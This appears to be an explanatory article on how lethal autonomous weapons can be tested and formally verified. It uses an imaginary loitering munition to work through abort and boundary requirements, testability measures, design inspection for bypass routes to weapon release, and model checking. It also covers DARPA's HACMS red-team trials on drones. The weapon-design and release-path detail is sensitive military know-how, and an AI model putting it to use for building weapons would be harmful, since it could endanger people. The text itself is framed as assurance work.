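# Testability of lethal autonomous weapons: what can be verified and how the evidence supports approval

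## What testability means for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The people who approve such a weapon have to judge beforehand how it will behave in places and against enemies that nobody can fully foresee, and much of their evidence comes from tests. Testability is the degree to which the weapon's design lets testers set up conditions, observe the results and so find faults. If two weapons behave equally well but one is much less testable, a long run of successful trials supports a much weaker conclusion about that one.

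This definition of an autonomous weapon follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. States have not agreed on a common definition, and interpretations assume different degrees of human control (*Trust or Bust*, 2024). The American definition depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the operator named only a model of tank and the missile found its own examples, because the Department of Defense does not count naming a general class of targets as selecting a target. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can call off an attack.

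### From sensor to operator link

Consider an imaginary munition, a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead. Its crew launches it to search a bounded area for one type of vehicle, such as a particular model of self-propelled gun. If it finds one within the time limit, it arms the warhead and dives at the vehicle. Otherwise, it flies to a safe point and disarms itself.

A camera and a thermal imager supply pictures, and a satellite receiver and inertial sensors supply the position. Recognition software takes each picture and returns a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Decision rules, written as ordinary program code, combine the label and score with the position, the time and any message from the operator, and either command an attack or continue the search. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, divides this part of the process into locating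 and identifying an object and then deciding whether it is a viable target, for example from its direction and speed. The release mechanism consists of the circuits and moving parts that arm the warhead on command. A radio link carries pictures and position to the operator and can carry an abort command back.

These parts work in a loop, since each picture can change the flight path and the flight path determines the next picture. For this reason, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) emphasises testing closed-loop behaviour for a similar layered arrangement in spacecraft. A recogniser that does well on still photographs may do worse in flight, where the munition's manoeuvres set the viewing angle and distance.

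The recogniser is a learned component, trained on many thousands of labelled pictures. No engineer wrote the rule it uses to tell a gun from a lorry. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of splitting such a collection at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The resulting score is a fair guide to how the recogniser handles similar pictures, but a poor guide to how it handles snow, new camouflage or decoys if the collection contains none. The munition's decision rules are explicit, symbolic software and raise different problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between the two kinds of software as a compromise, in which symbolic rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine-learned parts typically scale better. The munition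 contains both, so a method that suits one may be of little use on the other.

Engineers seldom design such a chain from scratch and can start from a reference architecture, a template of components and interfaces that many systems can follow. Norbert Oswald proposed one for the software of unmanned aircraft, including those on combat missions, arguing that these missions share flight control, sensor processing, data transmission and emergency procedures, and that developers would otherwise build many similar designs separately. The chain from sensor to operator link is an outline of a reference architecture. The design of the munition, with its particular camera, radio and version of the recogniser, is an instance architecture, and approval applies to that instance. Evidence about a shared component carries over to another instance only as far as the component and its surroundings stay the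 same. A new camera, for example, can change the recogniser's input even when the recogniser itself is unchanged.

### Four requirements and how exactly they can be stated

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines it mathematically as the set of acceptable outputs for each possible input. A failure is an output outside that set, and a fault is the defect that causes it.

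Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system which meets its specification does what its users and the law need in real conditions. If the munition recognises the listed gun faultlessly but both armies in the conflict use that model, it passes verification and fails validation, because recognising the model does not show which army the gun belongs to.

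Requirements for autonomous systems often reach testers in a poor state, among other things incomplete, subjective or untestable, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The imaginary munition has four requirements, which differ in how precisely anyone can write them down:

- R1: never attack outside the set area or time.
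- R2: never attack after receiving an abort command.
- R3: attack only what the recogniser labels as the listed type above a set confidence.
- R4: attack only what really is a lawful target in the circumstances.

Stated exactly, R1 requires every attack, at position p and time t, to satisfy p ∈ A and t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁, where A is the set area and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the permitted time. Anyone with an accurate track of the flight can tell whether the munition complied. But the software works with its own estimate of p, which jamming or false satellite signals can distort, so checking the software also requires a stated bound on the navigation error.

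R2 is also exact, once engineers define receipt (for instance, as the moment an authenticated message reaches the radio) and allow a short fixed delay for processing. It does not apply when jamming stops the message from arriving. A munition with a broken radio therefore satisfies R2 on every flight, which is a matter for validation.

R3 requires that the label equals the listed type and that the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. A programmer can write both comparisons in one line of code, and a tester can check that line completely. But the label and the score come from a learned component. Training shapes the score, and a score of 0.95 need not mean that 95 out of 100 labels with that score are correct. If the recogniser labels a civilian crane lorry as the gun with a score of 0.97, the munition can attack the lorry while fully complying with R3.

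That attack would breach R4, which has no complete formal statement. Even a correctly recognised gun may be a wreck, its crew may be surrendering, or so many civilians may be standing near it that the expected harm to them would be excessive. The munition's sensors record only some of the facts needed to judge these circumstances. Engineers can formalise fragments of R4, for example by excluding the grounds of a known hospital from the search area. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes going much further by turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into clauses that a legal officer reviews and a machine executes, though it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Such clauses could settle more cases in advance, but they would still need facts as input. Another learned component would probably have to detect that a crew is surrendering, for example,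 so the clause, like R3, would be exact but depend on an uncertain input.

Much of the work for R4 is therefore validation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) argues that validation should ideally accompany verification of autonomous decision-making, and that the checks must also cover any models of itself and its environment that the software relies on.

### Three meanings of testability

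Testability, like safety and performance, is a quality attribute, a measurable property of how well a system does its work. A function is what the system does, such as a munition finding and attacking a listed vehicle. Two designs with identical functions can differ in all three attributes.

The international standard for such attributes is ISO/IEC 25010. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), has nine main characteristics, including safety, which was not one of them in the 2011 edition. The standard places testability under maintainability and defines it as the capability of a product to let people design and perform an objective and feasible test of whether the product meets a requirement. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft companion standard on measurement, contains seven measures of testability, all of them proportions. They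 include the share of specified test functions that developers have built, the share of the code that test cases reach and the share of executed test cases that the product passes. These figures are easy to collect and useful for managing a test programme. However, none of them measures how likely testing would be to reveal a fault, and a product can pass 100% of its tests if the tests are trivial.

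The ISO/IEC meaning starts from a requirement, so it also depends on how well that requirement is written. An older standard, IEEE 1233, applies the word to the requirement itself. It defines testability as the degree to which a requirement's terms allow people to set test criteria and run tests, according to the version in the software company Squoring's glossary. By this definition, R1 and R2 have high testability, while R4 has low testability that no improvement to the munition's hardware or software will raise.

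Software architects describe testability in terms of control and observation. Control is the testers' ability to put a component into a chosen state and feed it chosen inputs. Observation is their ability to see what it then does, both internally and at its outputs. Zimmerer's *Software Design for Testability* therefore advises designers to build well-defined control and observation points into the architecture. For R1, control could mean feeding the software a position just beyond the boundary while the munition sits on a bench. Observation could mean reading the distance to the boundary that the software computes, which gives testers far more information than the absence of an attack command. *Software Architecture in Practice* (Bass, Clements and Kazman, 2021) defines testability as how easily tests make software reveal its faults, and more precisely as the probability that software with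 at least one fault will fail on its next test.

The probability comes from earlier work on software reliability. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, define testability as the predicted probability that tests will reveal existing faults when the inputs are chosen in a particular way. A test reveals a fault only if the input causes the program to execute the fault, the execution leaves an error in the program's data, and the error reaches an output. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the test passes despite the fault.

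Voas and Miller estimate each link by experiment. First, they count how often random inputs reach a given instruction. Next, they alter the instruction and count how often the data change, so that 345 changed results in 1,000 executions give an estimate of 0.345. Finally, they overwrite a value in the data and count how often the output changes. They also found that faults tend to stay hidden in software that maps many possible inputs onto few outputs, a warning sign that can be identified without an experiment. An autonomous weapon is an extreme case, since it reduces millions of pixels and a stream of navigation readings to a choice between attacking and not attacking.

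Maintenance engineers use "testability" in a different sense, which is common in defence documents. Bennett (2021), in *Testability*, collects definitions that concern how well a system detects and locates its own failed parts. In Bennett's worked example, the built-in tests detect 0.14 of an expected 0.15 failures per million hours, or about 93%. That figure covers parts that break, but not a boundary check that a programmer wrote incorrectly.

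### Why a run of passed tests can be weak evidence

Suppose a fault in the munition's boundary software sometimes makes it compute the distance to the boundary from an old position after a brief loss of the satellite signal. Suppose also that this happens on one flight in 20, and that on one in 50 of those flights a vehicle of the listed type is close enough to the boundary for the error to cause an attack outside the area. The munition then breaches R1 on one flight in 1,000. If testers watch only for attacks outside the area, the chance that 100 independent test flights all pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the fault caused a breach on one flight in ten, that chance would be about 0.00003.

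How far should the 100 passes change anyone's mind? Let p be the probability, before the flights, that the software has no such fault, and let h be the probability that a fault, if present, shows itself on any one flight. After n passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(no fault) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h)ⁿ).

With even odds at the start (p = 0.5) and h = 0.001, 100 flawless flights raise the probability that the fault is absent only from 50% to about 52%, despite their high cost.

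Now suppose the testers record the computed distance on every flight and compare it with an independent track, and this comparison catches 90% of the wrong values. They would then detect the fault on 4.5% of flights (0.05 × 0.9), whether or not a vehicle is near the boundary. The chance of 100 passes with the fault present falls to about 1%, and 100 passes would raise the probability that the fault is absent to about 99%. The comparison makes the fault easier to detect but doesn't make the software any safer in service.

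Bertolino and Strigini built this distinction into their definition of testability, which is the probability that a given oracle rejects the result when a faulty program is tested. The oracle is the person or mechanism that judges whether the program behaved correctly. They objected that under Voas and Miller's definition, a program can become more testable by failing more often when it has a fault, which makes it more dangerous if testing misses the fault. Better observation does not add this danger. The munition's requirements also need different oracles. A tracking radar and a map can serve as the oracle for R1, while the oracle for R4 is a group of people with legal and military training, who may disagree.

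Even when tests are demanding, the confidence that a pass justifies depends partly on how likely the program was to be fault-free before testing. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are fault-free, and a series of tests that a faulty program has only a 5% chance of passing. All 200 fault-free programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has a probability of 200/690, or 0.29, of being fault-free, well below the 95% that people might infer from the 5% pass rate for faulty programs.

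In practice nobody knows h. Estimates come from planting artificial faults, and Bertolino and Strigini warn that in complex software these may not resemble real faults, many of which arise where modules meet. The arithmetic is more useful for exposing an overconfident inference than for certifying a particular weapon. The recogniser, a learned component that has to interpret battlefield images, will almost certainly mislabel some of them, so the probability that it is free of faults is close to zero before testing begins. Testers instead have to find out how often it errs and in which conditions.

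## Inspecting the design: what testers can control and observe

In the boundary example, 100 flawless flights became strong evidence only when the testers recorded the distance that the software computed, which they can do only if the designers provided a way to read it. Testers can check this in drawings, interface documents and source code before anyone has built a munition, so the design is the earliest kind of evidence. Inspecting the design can show what testers will be able to control and observe, and which components can send commands to which others, but not how often the recogniser mistakes a lorry for a gun.

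### Measures that designers can build in

Bass and colleagues describe small design measures, which they call tactics, for making software easier to test. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted many of them in a report on judging whether software will be easy to maintain.

A test interface lets testers set and read values that a component's normal connections do not expose. On the munition, it could set the position, the clock and the state of the operator link, and return the computed distance to the boundary. *Testability Tactics*, a section of an earlier edition of Bass and colleagues' book, recommends keeping such interfaces separate from the ones the product needs to operate. Engineers can then remove them before delivery, but a reader's online notes on the book point out that the delivered code is then no longer the code the testers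 examined, and its timing may differ. If the interface stays in place, anyone who reaches it could give the software a false position. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the part that reads values, make the part that sets them work only with a connector on the test bench, and repeat the timing tests without the connector.

Record and replay means saving the data that cross an interface and feeding them back later. If a flight triggers the old-position fault, engineers can replay the satellite and inertial data on the bench until they find the cause. Replay is less useful once a correction changes the flight path. If the munition turned right in the recorded flight but would turn left after the correction, the recording has no pictures from the left turn, and testers need a simulator to produce them.

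With replaceable data sources, the decision rules work the same way whether a position comes from the satellite receiver, a file or a simulator, so testers can present many kinds of jamming without transmitting a jamming signal. They can also replace whole components. A stand-in for the recogniser that always returns the listed type with a score of 0.97 lets them examine the decision rules without a camera or a vehicle. A sandbox replaces the destination of outputs, for instance by sending the arming command to a recorder instead of a warhead. If the software keeps its current state in one place, a test can start ten seconds before the time limit without anyone flying the preceding hour.

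An assertion is a check inside the program that reports values that should never occur. One assertion could require the position to be less than half a second old whenever the software computes the distance. The fault in the example arises on one flight in 20, and this assertion would report it every time. A munition with the fault would then have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 flights, compared with 90% when testers watch only for attacks outside the area. But a programmer has to foresee the problem of old positions to write this assertion. An assertion also can't check whether the vehicle in the picture is really a gun, because the program has no better source for that fact than the recogniser.

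Limiting structural complexity by removing unnecessary connections between components, especially circular ones, also reduces the amount there is to test. For example, decision rules might depend on six yes-or-no conditions: the label matches, the score is high enough, the munition is inside the area, the time limit has not passed, the position is recent and no abort command has arrived. These have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, only one of which permits an attack, and testers can run them all in seconds. If the rules also depend on 20 yes-or-no settings from other components, the total rises to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Differences in order and timing add cases to both totals.

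Limiting nondeterminism means making the program give the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. If one process on the munition writes the position while another computes the distance, the result can depend on which finishes first, and a fault may vanish when testers repeat the flight. Designers can fix the order of the two processes and, during tests, the starting value of any random number generator. The Software Engineering Institute notes that testers may only need to watch the outputs of a deterministic system, but often have to look inside a nondeterministic one.

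The institute also suggests figures that reviewers can ask for, such as the share of components whose state testers can observe or control and the percentage of faults that engineers can reliably reproduce. It gives no target values. Even a high share of observable components would provide little assurance if testers could not observe the munition's decision software.

### What the Pentagon advises

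The Department of Defense gives its own testers similar, non-binding advice in its September 2025 guidebook, written mainly for independent government test teams. For each method, the guidebook lists the benefits, the drawbacks and the problems that the method helps to solve.

The department recommends an open architecture, in which modules connect through non-proprietary interfaces that the government owns. American law already requires this approach. An open architecture gives testers tools they can reuse from one weapon to the next and standard places to attach recording equipment. They can also give two competing recognisers the same inputs and compare the results. The department adds that testers need to verify that a programme has achieved the openness it planned.

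Code isolation separates critical software, such as flight control, from everything else, so that a change to the non-critical part needs only a short test. On the munition, the code that formats maintenance records could count as non-critical. Video compression could not, because the operator relies on the picture when deciding whether to abort. Nor could the recogniser, because a changed label can start an attack. The separation also has to hold while the software is running. If the maintenance code shares a processor with the boundary check and sometimes takes up all the processing time, a change to the maintenance code can delay the check.

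The department also recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means recording what the system perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached its decision. Suppose the munition dives at a crane lorry during a trial with an inert warhead. If the recorded picture is blurred, the cause may be the camera. If the picture is clear but the label is "gun", the recogniser or its training data is at fault. If the label is "lorry" but the attack command followed, the decision rules contain an error. An observer on the ground could not tell these three cases apart. The department warns about cost and the volume of data, and accepts that the records may not be enough to explain what an AI component did. They can show that the recogniser returned "gun" with a score of 0.97, but not which features of the lorry led to that result.

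*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposed building recording equipment into such systems permanently, so that exercises and operational missions would also supply data. When a munition attacks successfully, however, it destroys its recorder. Designers could have the munition transmit its record before impact, though jamming might prevent this, or they could protect the record in a casing like that of an aircraft's flight recorder. Otherwise, most of the missing records will be from flights that ended in an attack.

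Finally, the department recommends a test user interface that lets testers build scenarios, alter sensor readings, inject software faults and stop a test in an emergency. The department cautions that injected inputs may not reproduce the complexity of real surroundings. For example, injecting an abort message directly into the munition's decision rules tests the response to the message but not the radio that has to receive it.

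### The Air Force's reference architecture

The US Air Force is applying several of these ideas to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture is a government-owned standard for the interfaces between an aircraft and the software that directs its missions. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions, while a separate company can supply "mission autonomy" for tactics and other mission tasks. The Air Force published the standard in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

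The Air Force had announced in February 2026 that it was validating the architecture on aircraft from two manufacturers. According to its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, mission software from RTX Collins had begun semi-autonomous test flights on General Atomics' YFQ-42, and software from Shield AI had done the same on Anduril's YFQ-44. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026), an article on the law of armed conflict, describes the Collins flight, in which an operator on the ground issued high-level commands for four hours and the software interpreted and carried them out. Mako concludes that the validation confirmed mission software and aircraft could exchange data without vendor-specific modifications.

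Later flights tested the interfaces harder by switching software in the air. Anduril's aircraft changed from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during one flight, according to Smith. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched among three companies' software packages during a three-hour flight in April.

These results matter for testability because, if several packages accept the same inputs and return outputs in the same form, testers can run one set of scenarios on all of them. But the February announcement does not give the number of flights, pass criteria or error rates, or any results for recognising targets or withholding an attack. A recogniser could exchange data flawlessly and still be wrong half the time. The Collins flight provides little evidence about a weapon that selects its own targets, because an operator was giving the commands.

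The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says that the separation allows rapid updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness. This would be a benefit, but airworthiness concerns safe flight, so an aircraft would remain airworthy even if an update made its recogniser confuse crane lorries with guns. In an autonomous weapon, many of the most dangerous errors would be in the mission software, which is the part the architecture makes quickest to change. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page on the standard, says that engineers can move this software between aircraft in hours rather than months, but repeating the trials that show how it chooses targets would take far longer.

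The imaginary munition would probably follow a different architecture, the Air Force's one for smart weapons. That architecture covers the guidance software, airframe and sensors, but Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* lists the standard itself as not yet available.

### Checking one weapon against its template

Two weapons that follow the same reference architecture can still differ in ways that affect safety, so reviewers have to check each one. For every message that crosses an interface, they compare the format, units, permitted range, rate, and handling of late or missing messages with the standard. Software can do much of this automatically by sending valid and malformed messages.

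Checking that both sides interpret a message in the same way is harder. Suppose one supplier's time stamp records when the receiver measured the position, and another supplier's records when the receiver sent the message. The formats are identical, but the second kind of stamp can make an old position look fresh, and the half-second assertion would then pass despite the fault.

The reference architecture also lists which component may send data to which. Reviewers derive the actual connections from the source code, configuration files and wiring diagrams, and treat any connection that is not on the list as a defect until someone justifies it. On the munition, the operator link may send an abort command to the decision rules, but it should not be able to lower the confidence threshold during a flight.

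The connections that lead to weapon release need the closest attention. Reviewers can draw each component as a point and each connection as an arrow. A command could start from any of several sources, including the sensors, radio, timers and test port, and every path from a source to the release mechanism must pass through the decision rules. To check this, reviewers delete the decision rules from the drawing and see whether any source can still reach the release mechanism. A computer can do this almost instantly, even for thousands of components.

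Making the diagram complete is much harder. A maintenance socket, an area of memory shared by two programs or a voltage surge at power-up can each create a route that appears in no software diagram. A test interface that can set the munition's state to "armed" is also a bypass. Reviewers should therefore also try to trigger the release circuit on real hardware through each of the other connections. They also need a digital fingerprint of the code and recogniser they inspected, so they can later confirm that the delivered munitions contain the same versions.

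If the diagram is complete and the check succeeds, every attack command passes through the code that enforces R1, R2 and R3. That code may still contain mistakes, and even correct code would act on a wrong label from the recogniser.

### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

Supporters of modular design argue that it makes a system verifiable, because engineers can check each module separately and then rely on its interface. Porter and colleagues recommended common, modular architectures partly because they make testing more efficient. The argument is strong for the munition's decision rules, because testers can isolate them and run all 64 combinations. A single neural network that turned pictures directly into attack commands would have no such component to isolate.

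The argument is weaker for the munition as a whole. Suppose the navigation module's specification allows it to repeat the last known position for up to two seconds after losing the satellite signal, while the boundary check's specification assumes positions accurate to within 10 metres. At 50 metres a second, a two-second-old position is 100 metres out, so the munition can attack outside its area even though both modules meet their specifications. Two modules fit together only if everything the first guarantees satisfies what the second assumes. The Software Engineering Institute makes the related point that interfaces remove dependence on another module's internal code but are likely to leave dependence on its timing and quality of service. A run-time monitor, a simple component that can overrule a complex one, would fail in the same way if it used the same outdated position.

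There is no comparable guarantee for the recogniser, only an error rate that varies with the conditions. Suppose the designers add a second recogniser, which uses the thermal imager, and require both to agree before an attack. Each mislabels 2% of crane lorries as guns. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the lorries. But some lorries may be hard for both to identify, perhaps because netting hides the crane. If the second recogniser mislabels half of the lorries that the first does, the figure is 1%, 25 times as high. Separate tests of the two recognisers would not reveal this, so testers have to test both on the same lorries.

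Problems can also arise when weapons interact. Two munitions searching overlapping areas might both recognise the same gun, and each might comply with R1, R2 and R3. If the second arrives a few minutes after the first, when medics have reached the wounded crew, its attack could breach R4. Porter and colleagues call such effects emergent behaviour and recommend testing interacting systems together, in live trials as well as simulation.

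The Department of Defense favours modular designs but acknowledges in its guidebook that they can hide growing dependencies between components, which can make the root cause of a failure difficult to find. Modularity makes R1, R2 and R3 much easier to check, provided that reviewers also examine the assumptions built into each module about the others. The assurance case, the structured argument for approving the weapon, should list those assumptions. Modularity helps much less with R4, because so many of the relevant facts lie outside the munition.

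### What suppliers withhold

All these inspections require access to the software. Porter and colleagues reported that proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. Testers who can't see how a system makes decisions have little basis for predicting what it will do in situations they haven't tested. Porter and colleagues recommended that testers have rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data the systems generate.

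An open architecture does not by itself provide access to a weapon's software. The Department of the Air Force's options for future designs include a black-box subsystem within an open government architecture, so a weapon could conform to the architecture at every interface and still contain software that the government cannot read.

If a supplier withholds a module's source code, reviewers can't trace the connections inside it, so they can look for a bypass only outside the module. If the supplier delivers the recogniser and the decision rules as one sealed module, testers can see only the pictures going in and the attack commands coming out, and they can't check R3 at all.

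Without the training data, testers can't tell whether it included snow or decoys, or whether some test pictures were also used in training, which would inflate the score. The Department of Defense notes that its testers sometimes cannot access or duplicate key data that vendors hold, and that vendors may use their own labels without explaining them clearly. Without the weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, testers can still submit pictures and read the answers, but they cannot analyse the network itself.

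Even with all of this material, nobody could read the recogniser as a list of rules. The department accepts that directly evaluating a machine-learning algorithm can be impossible, because the patterns it uses depend not only on the code and design objectives but also on the training data. Access to source code therefore helps testers most with the decision rules, while training data is especially useful for inspecting the recogniser.

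Mako's article for the Lieber Institute finds that proprietary algorithms limit how thoroughly governments can examine software in weapons reviews, which assess whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Mako also argues that standard interfaces reduce some of these barriers by producing traceable performance data from several vendors. Such data can show how a sealed recogniser performed on the inputs testers chose. They are a poor substitute for the bypass check, because a trial may never trigger an unknown route to weapon release.

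Governments have the most leverage to demand access before they choose a supplier. When the Air Force awarded contracts to build the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft in June 2026, six other companies had yet to compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). At that stage, a buyer can still make access to code, training data and weights a condition of winning the contract.

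## Proving the conventional software and the monitors

A buyer who has the source code can ask engineers to prove properties of it as well as inspect it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification for every input covered by the stated assumptions. In the boundary example, a proof that the software never permits an attack outside the area would rule out a fault if the assumptions hold, whereas 100 flawless flights could only make one less likely. The method suits the munition's decision rules, but neural networks such as the recogniser need different techniques.

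### Searching every state for a violation

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. To check R1 and R2, engineers first reduce the munition to the facts that matter, which three variables can represent here. The phase is *search*, *authorised*, *release* or *ended*. "Inside" is true when the munition is within the set area and the permitted time. "Abort" becomes true when the radio receives an abort command, and then stays true. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states.

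The munition starts in the search phase, inside the area, with no abort. One thing happens at each step. During search or after authorisation, the outside world can change "inside" in either direction or deliver an abort command. Otherwise the software acts, following these rules:

- From *search*, it moves to *authorised* if the munition is inside and no abort has arrived. If an abort has arrived, it moves to *ended*.
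- From *authorised*, it moves to *release* when the arming circuit is ready.
- From *release*, it moves straight to *ended*, where the model stops.

The model lets the recogniser report a matching vehicle at any moment, so whatever the checker proves will hold however badly the recogniser performs.

Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every step from now on", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

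R1: G (release → inside)

R2: G (abort → G ¬release)

Under the first formula, the munition is inside whenever it releases. Under the second, there is no release at or after the step when an abort arrives.

The checker lists the three states the munition can reach in one step, then the five new ones it can reach in two, and tests each against the formulas. At the third step it finds a violation of R2 and prints the sequence that led to it.

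| Step | Event | Phase | Inside | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | search | yes | no |
| 1 | Software authorises an attack | authorised | yes | no |
| 2 | Abort command arrives | authorised | yes | yes |
| 3 | Arming circuit is ready | release | yes | yes |

The programmer made the software check for an abort before authorising the attack, but not again before release. Flight tests could easily miss this fault. If the arming circuit takes 0.2 seconds and testers send one abort at a random moment in an hour-long flight with one attack, the chance that the abort arrives between authorisation and release is 1 in 18,000. Operators are more likely to abort when they see an attack beginning, so the fault could occur much more often in use than in such tests. The software also violates R1 if, between authorisation and release, the munition crosses the boundary.

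The programmer repairs the design by making the software check both conditions again at the moment of release. If the munition has left the area, the software returns to searching, and if an abort has arrived, it ends the mission. The checker now visits all 12 reachable states and finds none that breaks either formula, which proves that the model satisfies both.

R2 forbids a release after an abort but doesn't require the munition to stand down. To require that, engineers can add G (abort → F ended), where F means "now or at some later step". The checker rejects even the repaired design on this formula, because the model allows the munition to cross the boundary back and forth forever without the software ever taking a step. The engineers have to assume that the software eventually acts. On real hardware, someone then has to show that the processor runs this task on time.

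Larger models soon become unmanageable, since thirty more yes-or-no variables would raise the 16 states to about 17 billion. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes several ways to limit this growth. Abstraction discards detail, as this model does by reducing the position to inside or outside. This produces false alarms, such as a sequence in which the munition crosses the boundary faster than any aircraft could fly. Other methods skip states that are provably equivalent to ones already explored, or use a formula to represent a large set of states at once. All of these methods have limits, because the general problem is intractable or, for software with unlimited memory, undecidable.

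### Proving a requirement for every position

Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. Engineers write the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, checks every step. For the repaired design, the argument rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves (∧ means "and"):

release → (inside ∧ ¬abort)

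The invariant is true at the start because the munition is searching. Only one rule leads to release. It requires both conditions, and neither can change during the release step, so the invariant holds at every step. R1 follows directly. R2 follows because "abort" never becomes false again, so any later release would contradict the invariant.

This kind of reasoning saves no work for 16 states, but it also covers real positions, which are far too numerous to list. Suppose the navigation error never exceeds 10 metres and at most 20 milliseconds pass between the last check and the release. At 50 metres a second, the munition flies at most 1 metre in that time. If the software permits release only when the estimated position is more than 11 metres inside the boundary, the true position at release must also be inside. This is true for an area of any shape and for every estimated position. A small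 margin on the clock deals with the time limit in the same way.

The proof assumes the 10 metres, the 20 milliseconds and the 50 metres a second. If false satellite signals push the navigation error to 300 metres, the proof is still logically valid but no longer applies, and the munition can attack outside its area.

### Two aircraft and their attackers

Engineers have used these methods on real aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to protect vehicles against remote hacking. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

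At the start, a red team of professional penetration testers spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and source code. The testers took over the quadcopter in flight and shut out its operator. They compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it was memory safe, which ruled out a large family of attacks that corrupt memory. They also proved that the quadcopter dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that its motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached the aircraft. This last property has the same form as the rule that an abort must eventually end the mission, and neither covers messages lost to jamming.

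Cofer and colleagues reasoned about a whole aircraft by writing a contract for each component in temporal logic, stating the component's assumptions about its surroundings and its guarantees. They then used a model checker to try to derive the aircraft's overall contract from those of its parts, which produced a counterexample if the derivation failed. They checked in this way that the helicopter obeyed a ground station only if that station had the authority for the command. The same method would expose the mismatch between the munition's navigation module and its boundary check. The contracts of the lowest-level components still needed separate evidence, which could come from ordinary tests.

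The aircraft's mission computers ran seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. For some configurations, it has also proved that the machine code matches the C code and that one program cannot alter another's data without permission.

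After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to break into the quadcopter remotely and failed. In the second phase, the programme gave the team administrator control of the partition that ran the quadcopter's camera software. The team destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight. In the final demonstrations on the helicopter, a doctored maintenance device and malicious camera software also failed to send the aircraft out of its zone. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes one of these flights, in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board.

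Failure by skilled attackers who had the source code is much stronger evidence of security than failure by attackers who had to guess how the system worked. Such attacks also test the assumptions behind the proofs, which the proofs cannot do. In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they also failed. An open challenge provides weaker evidence, since it is hard to know how much effort anyone made. DARPA has since announced that the US Air Force will use formal methods in its programme for the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone.

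### What lay outside the proofs

The HACMS teams assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers had no physical access to it. They also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft. Similarly, if the munition's crew entered the wrong search area, the software would correctly enforce R1 for that area.

Some of the software had no proof either. Cofer and colleagues report that the helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system and that the team had not verified most of the tool that assembled the final software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the argument connecting the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal.

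According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's proofs rely on the correct behaviour of about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the processor itself and any device that can write to memory directly. The project's experience suggests that such a list is a good guide to where faults will appear. Since completing the proof in 2009, the project has reported no failures of functional correctness in about 10,000 lines of verified code, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Testers with limited time should therefore concentrate on the assumptions.

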